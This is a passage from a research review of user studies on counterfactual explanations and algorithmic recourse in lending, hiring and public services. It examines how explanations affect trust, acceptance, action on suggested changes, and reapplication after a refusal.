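Showing people counterfactuals instead of the verdict alone had almost as large an effect as showing them regions instead of points. The first effect was not statistically significant, largely because Warren and colleagues had about 42 people in each group, while VanNostrand and colleagues had about 126.

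A wider review, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), points to an effect of similar size. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of all kinds of explanation and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This would equal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations if every study had compared two equal groups. At that correlation, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The review did not examine how well people understood the explanations, and most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

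Small changes to a counterfactual seem to matter even less. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023), people saw counterfactuals for single cases, counterfactuals for groups of cases, or group counterfactuals with a hint. Trust and satisfaction tended to be higher with the hint, but the three conditions did not differ significantly overall. (The paper gives identical test results for satisfaction and confidence, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

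### Learning something unwelcome

Explanations can also reduce trust by showing people something they dislike, and this may be why the average gains are so modest. Schoeffer and colleagues used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, to separate two effects of giving people more information:

$$\text{total effect on trust} = 0.37 \times 0.78 - 0.09 \approx 0.20$$

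Each extra step of information raised informational fairness (how well informed people felt) by 0.37 points, and each point of informational fairness went with 0.78 points more trust. When extra information didn't make people feel better informed, it lowered their trust slightly, by 0.09 points per step.

The negative effect is small, but participants' comments make it believable. Many objected to the lender considering gender, education or marital status at all. Some felt better after learning that gender was the least important factor. Others noticed that the explanations were inconsistent, since one counterfactual recommended changing the length of the loan, which ranked near the bottom of the importance list.

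The 0.78 needs to be interpreted with more caution. Schoeffer and colleagues randomly assigned the information people received, but not how well informed they felt, so someone who already trusted the lender may have felt well informed more easily. The two questionnaires also overlap. One of the fairness statements was "I understand the process by which the decision was made", and two of the trust statements began "Based on my understanding of the decision-making procedures", so a person who agreed with one would find it awkward to reject the others.

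Most of VanNostrand and colleagues' participants found the explanations easy to follow, but 69 of the 252 couldn't see why the algorithm required those particular values. Some explanations included advice to borrow more or earn less. One participant called this "sketchy", and another thought the lender was trying to push people into debt. Both were suspicious because they understood the advice. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that such advice can have an innocent reason, for instance if very small loans aren't profitable, but applicants can't know that unless the lender tells them.

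Whether suspicion like this is a failure or a success of the explanation depends on whether the lender deserves it. Schoeffer and colleagues propose building one trustworthy system and one untrustworthy one to see whether people can tell them apart. Röber and colleagues say they would have needed to vary the model's accuracy to know whether the extra reliance in their experiment was warranted. John-Mathews had started a similar experiment on loans, with another 400 people and an algorithm that refuses applicants because they are women, to find out which explanations help participants notice the discrimination.

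## Whether understanding and trust lead people to accept, act and reapply

Lenders and designers hope that refused applicants who understand the decision and trust the process will accept the refusal, make the suggested changes and apply again. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly by asking people what they would do. Very few studies have measured both trust and action.

### Five plans for a car loan

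Most searches for counterfactuals return the smallest change, on the assumption that people will accept it and act on it. Tominaga and colleagues tested this assumption with 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, job title and years of service, and after two weeks the fictional lender refused every application.

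Each person then received five plans for getting approved. The researchers built the plans by comparing the person's profile with others from a pool of 4,057 and presenting the differences as changes to make. One plan had as few changes as possible, one had the smallest total change, and the researchers picked the rest at random. Participants rated on a 7-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The researchers dropped 72 plans that included a change the person said was impossible, which left 1,738.

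They then fitted a model of this form:

$$Y_{iu} = \theta_u + s_u(x_{iu}) + \varepsilon_{iu}$$

*Y* is person *u*'s rating of plan *i*, *θ* is how favourably that person tends to rate plans, and *x* is the plan's sparsity or proximity. The curve *s* can bend, so the model can fit an effect that weakens as plans get more demanding.

| Question | Number of changes (sparsity) | Total size of changes (proximity) |
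|---|---|---|
| Is this a reasonable explanation? | no relationship (*p* = 1.00) | no relationship (*p* = 0.35) |
| Would you carry it out? | related (*p* < 0.001) | related (*p* < 0.001) |

People were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as plans became more demanding and then levelled off, so a plan with twelve changes put people off only slightly more than one with six. One participant said of a change in working hours, "I'd do it in a heartbeat", but another did not want to rearrange their life just to apply for a loan.

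This supports the usual search as a way to find plans people might follow, but only near the bottom of the scale. It does not support the idea that people find small changes more convincing as explanations. Some participants found them less convincing. One learned that a university degree instead of a junior college degree would have reversed the decision, and wrote "That's it?" Another, whose plan was to telework two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating. Someone whose plan involved rising from ordinary employee to company president gave the explanation the highest rating, because "The career is too different".

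An easy change can therefore make a refusal hard to believe, but most people can't have reacted this way. If they had distrusted small changes and accepted large ones, ratings of the explanations would have risen with distance, but the ratings stayed flat. Tominaga and colleagues found large differences between individuals, so some people probably thought small changes were reasonable, though others thought them absurd.

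*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar test with AI models in place of people. The models rated their willingness to carry out 200 plans for 39 refused applicants in a German credit dataset, and generally gave lower ratings to plans that demanded more of the applicant. Designers could use such ratings to weed out hopeless plans cheaply. The ratings are poor evidence of what applicants would do, because the models don't have to repay debts or change jobs themselves.

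### The reason nobody received

The participant who wrote "That's it?" was right to be suspicious. The fictional lender had one rule, which was to refuse any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's annual income. Everyone had asked for a third of theirs. If *I* is a person's income and *I′* is the income they would have needed, then

$$\frac{I}{3} \le \frac{I'}{4} \quad \Rightarrow \quad I' \ge \frac{4}{3} I$$

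so everyone needed to earn a third more, or borrow less. The researchers chose comparison profiles from people who earned enough, but they left income out of the plans. Otherwise every plan would have recommended a pay rise, and they could not have tested plans with a single change of some other kind.

So none of the plans gave the real reason. Someone who got the degree without a pay rise would have been refused again under the same rule. The study fairly tests how people react to larger and smaller changes, but it can't show whether they accept true explanations more readily than false ones.

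The study shows that people can accept a false explanation. One participant's plan included a doctorate and two side jobs, neither of which had anything to do with the refusal. The participant still found the plan fairly reasonable as an explanation, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry about advice that presents a refusal as the applicant's own failing, and their worry applies here, even though the researchers did not intend to mislead anyone about a real loan.

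People can also disbelieve true explanations. One of the 60-year-olds in the earlier example scored 97 and would have got the loan by owing $2,000 less. A letter that mentioned only the $2,000 might seem ridiculous. If it also gave the applicant's score and the 100 needed for the loan, the small change would make sense, because the applicant would know the decision had been close. Understanding could plausibly help people accept a decision in such cases, although the car-loan study didn't test letters like this.

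### The reaction before the explanation

People have usually reacted to a refusal before they read the reasons for it. The same researchers studied this first reaction in a second car-loan experiment with 534 people, summarised by NTT (2025), the Japanese telecommunications company where two of them work. People who rejected the decision at first thought less of the plan that followed and were less likely to accept the decision in the end. The first reaction may not have caused the later ones, because a generally suspicious person would dislike both the refusal and the plan.

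Some people did change their minds, and they tended to think that the plan justified the outcome, made the lender's criteria clear, proposed something feasible, and took account of fairness and real circumstances. These qualities include what defenders of both understanding and recourse want from an explanation. The list comes from the researchers' interpretation of participants' comments, described in the Japanese journal version, *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026). The researchers did not vary these qualities one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

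### Limits first, then preferences

A measure that includes how hard each change is for the person might predict which plan people prefer better than distance alone does. Choudhury and colleagues first set the difficulty of each change themselves. In their pilot, people chose the plan that scored best under these fixed weights only 36% of the time. One participant, to the researchers' surprise, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less.

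For their main study they interviewed 41 people twice over Zoom, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, participants imagined 25 refusals and chose between two plans for each. The researchers used these choices to estimate how willing each person was to change each feature, with a standard model of paired comparisons:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

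A high *β* means that the person would readily change that feature, so the researchers used its negative as the weight *w*. They then multiplied each scaled change *δ* by its weight and added up the results, to get a personal version of proximity:

$$\text{weighted proximity} = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

In the second interview, people chose between a plan with low personally weighted proximity and one with low ordinary proximity. They picked the personally weighted plan 80% of the time.

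The interviewers also looked for when a change became unacceptable. If a participant preferred earning $500 more a month to borrowing $1,000 less, the interviewer raised the $500 to $1,000, then to $1,500, until the person switched to the other plan or rejected both. One participant would not consider a credit score above 780, which would take years of punctual payments. Another couldn't raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Round numbers might have made a plan easier to take in, but they made no difference to people's choices, with the rounded version of a change chosen 51% of the time.

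Choudhury and colleagues combined these results into a two-stage model, in which people first discard any plan that exceeds one of their limits and then choose the remaining plan with the lowest weighted proximity. Suppose our 65-year-old could earn at most $20,000 more and finds repaying debt three times as hard, on the scaled measure, as raising income. In a new option, explanation D, the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned $66,000 and owed $2,000.

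| | Extra income | Debt to repay | Ordinary proximity | Weighted proximity | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.30 | yes |
| C | $25,000 | $15,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.15 | no |
| D | $16,000 | $18,000 | 0.52 | 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.24 | yes |

Ordinary proximity would select B, and weights alone would select C, which the applicant can't carry out. The two-stage model selects D.

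The model correctly predicted people's choices in 27 of 32 cases (84%), but a sample this small is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers tested the model on the same interviews they had used to develop it, which they acknowledge may have inflated its measured accuracy.

In 337 of the 369 scenarios that the researchers presented in their search for limits, the participant found at most one of the two plans acceptable. A bank that sends a single counterfactual could therefore easily pick the wrong one. A preference between plans is also weak evidence that someone would act on the preferred plan, because people who are made to choose will name the less bad option even if they would follow neither.

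### Asking applicants what they can do

A lender could let applicants adjust the plans themselves, since it can't interview each one for two hours. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), 30 people played refused applicants, using profiles from a US lending company, and searched for a plan they could use. The software offered up to three plans at a time, and participants could ask for new ones up to five times. Depending on the round, they could set limits, such as a maximum increase in income, weight each feature by how hard it was to change, do both, or do neither.

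| What participants could set | Share of attempts that produced a useful plan |
|---|---|
| Limits | 92% |
| Weights | 90% |
| Both | 95% |

Each row covers 60 attempts, so the gap between the best and worst is three attempts. Participants' experience differed more than their results. They found that weights took more effort than limits and were more frustrating. A weight makes the search less likely to change a feature but doesn't rule the change out. Many participants didn't know what the software did with the weights, and one complained that it had changed a feature they had given a weight of 10. When participants could also set limits, they used weights less often and set them lower.

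This fits well with the two-stage model. People seem able to state their limits, which settle the first stage, but they struggle to put numbers on their preferences. A lender could therefore ask applicants for their limits, then let them choose from several plans within those limits without assigning weights to their preferences.

The high success rates look more encouraging than the results of Budde and colleagues' simulations, in which strict limits often left applicants with no plan. But the participants could relax a limit and try again, which the simulated applicants could not do. The participants were also inventing the applicant's circumstances, so they could decide more easily than a real applicant that another $5,000 was available.

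Fourteen of the 30 said they would want to interact with such a system however good its first suggestion was, partly to see whether a better plan existed. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that people who tried *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), a tool for customising plans, also preferred personalised plans to the default ones. But too much freedom can be tiresome. *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the longer people spent on an interface they had to explore alone, the less efficient and attractive they tended to find it. People who spent longer on a guided interface tended to rate it higher.

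Customisation may help people find something they can do, but the 30-person study deliberately did not measure whether they understood or trusted the model. Control may not bring understanding, since Kölmel and colleagues' students learned no more with sliders than without them.

### Planning for a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues went beyond preferences and checked whether people's plans would work. Their participants acted as careers advisers to students turned down for internships. A student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course taken added one star. Advisers could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. The student was short of money and might be evicted, so advisers had to get them accepted as early as possible. The sooner the student was accepted, the larger the adviser's bonus.

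Every adviser worked with two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual showed one set of star ratings that would have won the student the internship. Reason codes listed, in order, the three skills that counted most, but not how many stars the student needed in each.

The model had no information about the student's timetable. Sometimes a student could take the recommended courses within two semesters. In other cases, they took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two. Three experiments each compared reason codes with a more detailed explanation. The table gives the result for the detailed explanation first, then for reason codes.

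| Compared with reason codes | People | Plans that succeeded | Average semesters when the timetable conflicted | Preferred the detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.90 and 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 100 | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.62 and 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.95 and 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly increase the success rate, even though it gave people a recipe guaranteed to work. When the timetable conflicted with the recipe, students given a counterfactual took longer, averaging 2.90 semesters in their successful plans. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so only about one in ten of theirs took two, compared with roughly half with reason codes. This was a large effect (*r* = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). When the timetable fitted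 the recipe, counterfactuals had a small advantage, at 2.00 semesters compared with 2.08.

The advisers' comments suggest why. Most advisers who read a counterfactual simply followed it. Those given reason codes started with the most important skill but were more willing to move down the list when a course came too late. They also mentioned time more often, and one called the reason codes "more like advice".

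Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. They also helped when one of them fitted the timetable, with an average of 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither fitted, almost everyone followed one anyway, and some felt they had no choice.

Whether that is worse than using reason codes depends on how much a delay would hurt the student. The average number of semesters excludes failed plans, which were more common with reason codes. If the overall success rates also held for the conflicting timetables, giving students two counterfactuals would get about 88 in 100 accepted, but only about 4 of them early. Reason codes would get about 72 accepted, 46 of them early. A student facing eviction should therefore prefer reason codes, while one who can wait should prefer the counterfactuals.

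The experiments count against the view that recourse requires telling people exactly what to do. Reason codes describe what the decision mostly depended on, the kind of information Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want people to have. Here that information helped people find a route that the designers of the explanation had not foreseen. But Upadhyay and colleagues did not test how well participants understood the model, so better understanding is a likely but unproven explanation of the result.

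Reason codes were also more useful in this task than they would be at a bank, because every course added exactly one star, so knowing the order of importance was nearly enough to make a sensible plan. Our 65-year-old could not learn from the codes "age, debt" that $1,000 of debt removes as many points as $3,000 of income adds, or how many points are missing. The advisers were also planning for someone else, who would do all the studying.

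In all three experiments, about three quarters of people preferred the more detailed explanation. They preferred the bar chart even though it made no difference to success and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable conflicted. Belton and colleagues' credit experiment had the same mismatch between what people liked and what helped them, so a bank that chose its letters by asking customers what they preferred would probably never send reason codes.

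### Applying again without trusting the model

The studies of car loans, credit plans and internships did not measure trust, so they can't show whether trust makes people act. The most relevant evidence comes from three experiments in Gemalmaz and Yin's *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), with 368, 713 and 416 people. Participants could reapply to a model that was sometimes openly unfair.

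Participants played small-business owners and started with 600 coins. Each loan application cost 50 coins and paid 100 if the model approved it. They had to apply once and could then apply up to nine more times. Before each reapplication, they could pay 5 coins for a chance to raise their credit score by one level, which worked 44% of the time in the first experiment. The fair model approved 15% of applicants at the lowest level and 7 percentage points more at each level above it. The unfair model gave one group an approval rate 20 percentage points higher than the other's at every level. After each application, participants saw how the model had treated both groups but received no explanation of its decisions.

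People in the disadvantaged group thought the unfair model was less fair, but they were no less likely to keep applying to it or to try to improve their scores. This was still true in the third experiment, where the groups were men and women.

The payoffs make this less surprising. With a success rate of 44%, raising a score by one level costs about 11 coins on average, and under the fair model each level adds 7 coins to the expected return on every later application, so anyone who plans to apply twice more should pay to improve. Similar arithmetic applies to someone who thinks the model is unfair, because their opinion doesn't change the value of a loan.

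Reapplying is therefore poor evidence of trust. A lender that counted returning applicants as satisfied ones would be badly mistaken.

The chance to improve may keep people in an unfair system. In an earlier experiment by Gemalmaz and Yin, people could leave but had no way to raise their scores, and whether the model favoured their group did affect whether they stayed. The two experiments weren't designed to be compared, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, offering recourse could reduce the pressure on institutions to fix unfair models, because fewer people would leave.

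Trust may matter more when the benefit of acting is uncertain. The NTT summary also covers a study of health guidance interviews, in which people were more motivated to pursue their goals when they thought the interviewer had integrity. Interviewers who spent more time giving personalized insights seemed to have more integrity than those who spent more time building trust. The advice came from humans and the study measured motivation, so it is limited evidence about how people respond to a bank's letters. But it fits the idea that people judge an adviser partly by whether the advice shows attention to their case.

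### Whether to let a machine decide

Uptake also includes choosing an automated decision when a human one is available. In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that bank customers generally preferred a human loan officer, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted the algorithm more when they found its process more comprehensible. This is some of the most direct support for a link between understanding and uptake. But people can wrongly think they understand a process. In John-Mathews's experiment, people who read counterfactuals felt better able to predict the model but predicted it less accurately.

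Langer and Valera asked people how attractive each of five banks was as a place to get a home loan, which is close to measuring the decision to apply. Attractiveness correlated about equally with feeling able to act on the letters (0.61) and feeling properly informed (0.60), and slightly more with fairness (0.66). People who liked one quality of the letters tended to like the others too, so these correlations can't show which quality would lead applicants to reapply.

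In public services, people may accept less accurate decisions in exchange for faster ones. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a US survey of 987 people, a fifth of whom said they claimed welfare benefits. They chose between a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim and an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5 to 30 percentage points more claims. On average, people answering for themselves were willing to give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. Claimants were more reluctant than others to let the AI decide, so an agency that surveyed the general public would overestimate how willing its claimants were. People might also support the program for its speed without understanding or trusting it.

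### What applicants do after a real refusal

All of these results come from imagined decisions, games or stated preferences. Gemalmaz and Yin observed repeated choices, but an improvement cost 5 coins and took one click, whereas our applicant would need $20,000 and perhaps two years to act on Explanation B.

These experiments don't show how far action falls short of intention. If the shortfall is the same for every kind of letter, the experiments may still rank the letters correctly, but it may well differ. A precise plan could help people get started, as the recourse-first view implies, or discourage them by showing exactly how far they have to go. Reason codes might leave people more flexible, as they did for the advisers, or with no idea where to begin.

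A lender could find out by sending different letters at random. Suppose 12% of refused applicants currently reapply and the lender wants to know whether a new letter would raise this to 15%. Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size formulas, it would need about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{6.2 \times (0.106 + 0.128)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}600$$

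people for each letter. That is a lot for a university laboratory and not many for a large bank. To connect reapplication with understanding and trust, the bank would also have to test what people had learned from the letter and ask whether they trusted it, before they knew the second decision.

Hiring and public services would need different measures of an explanation's effect. A rejected job applicant usually applies elsewhere, so the employer that sent the explanation may never see its effect. Someone refused a benefit may have no other agency to apply to and may reapply out of need. Researchers could learn more from whether that person requests a human review, provided they also know whether the refusal was correct.
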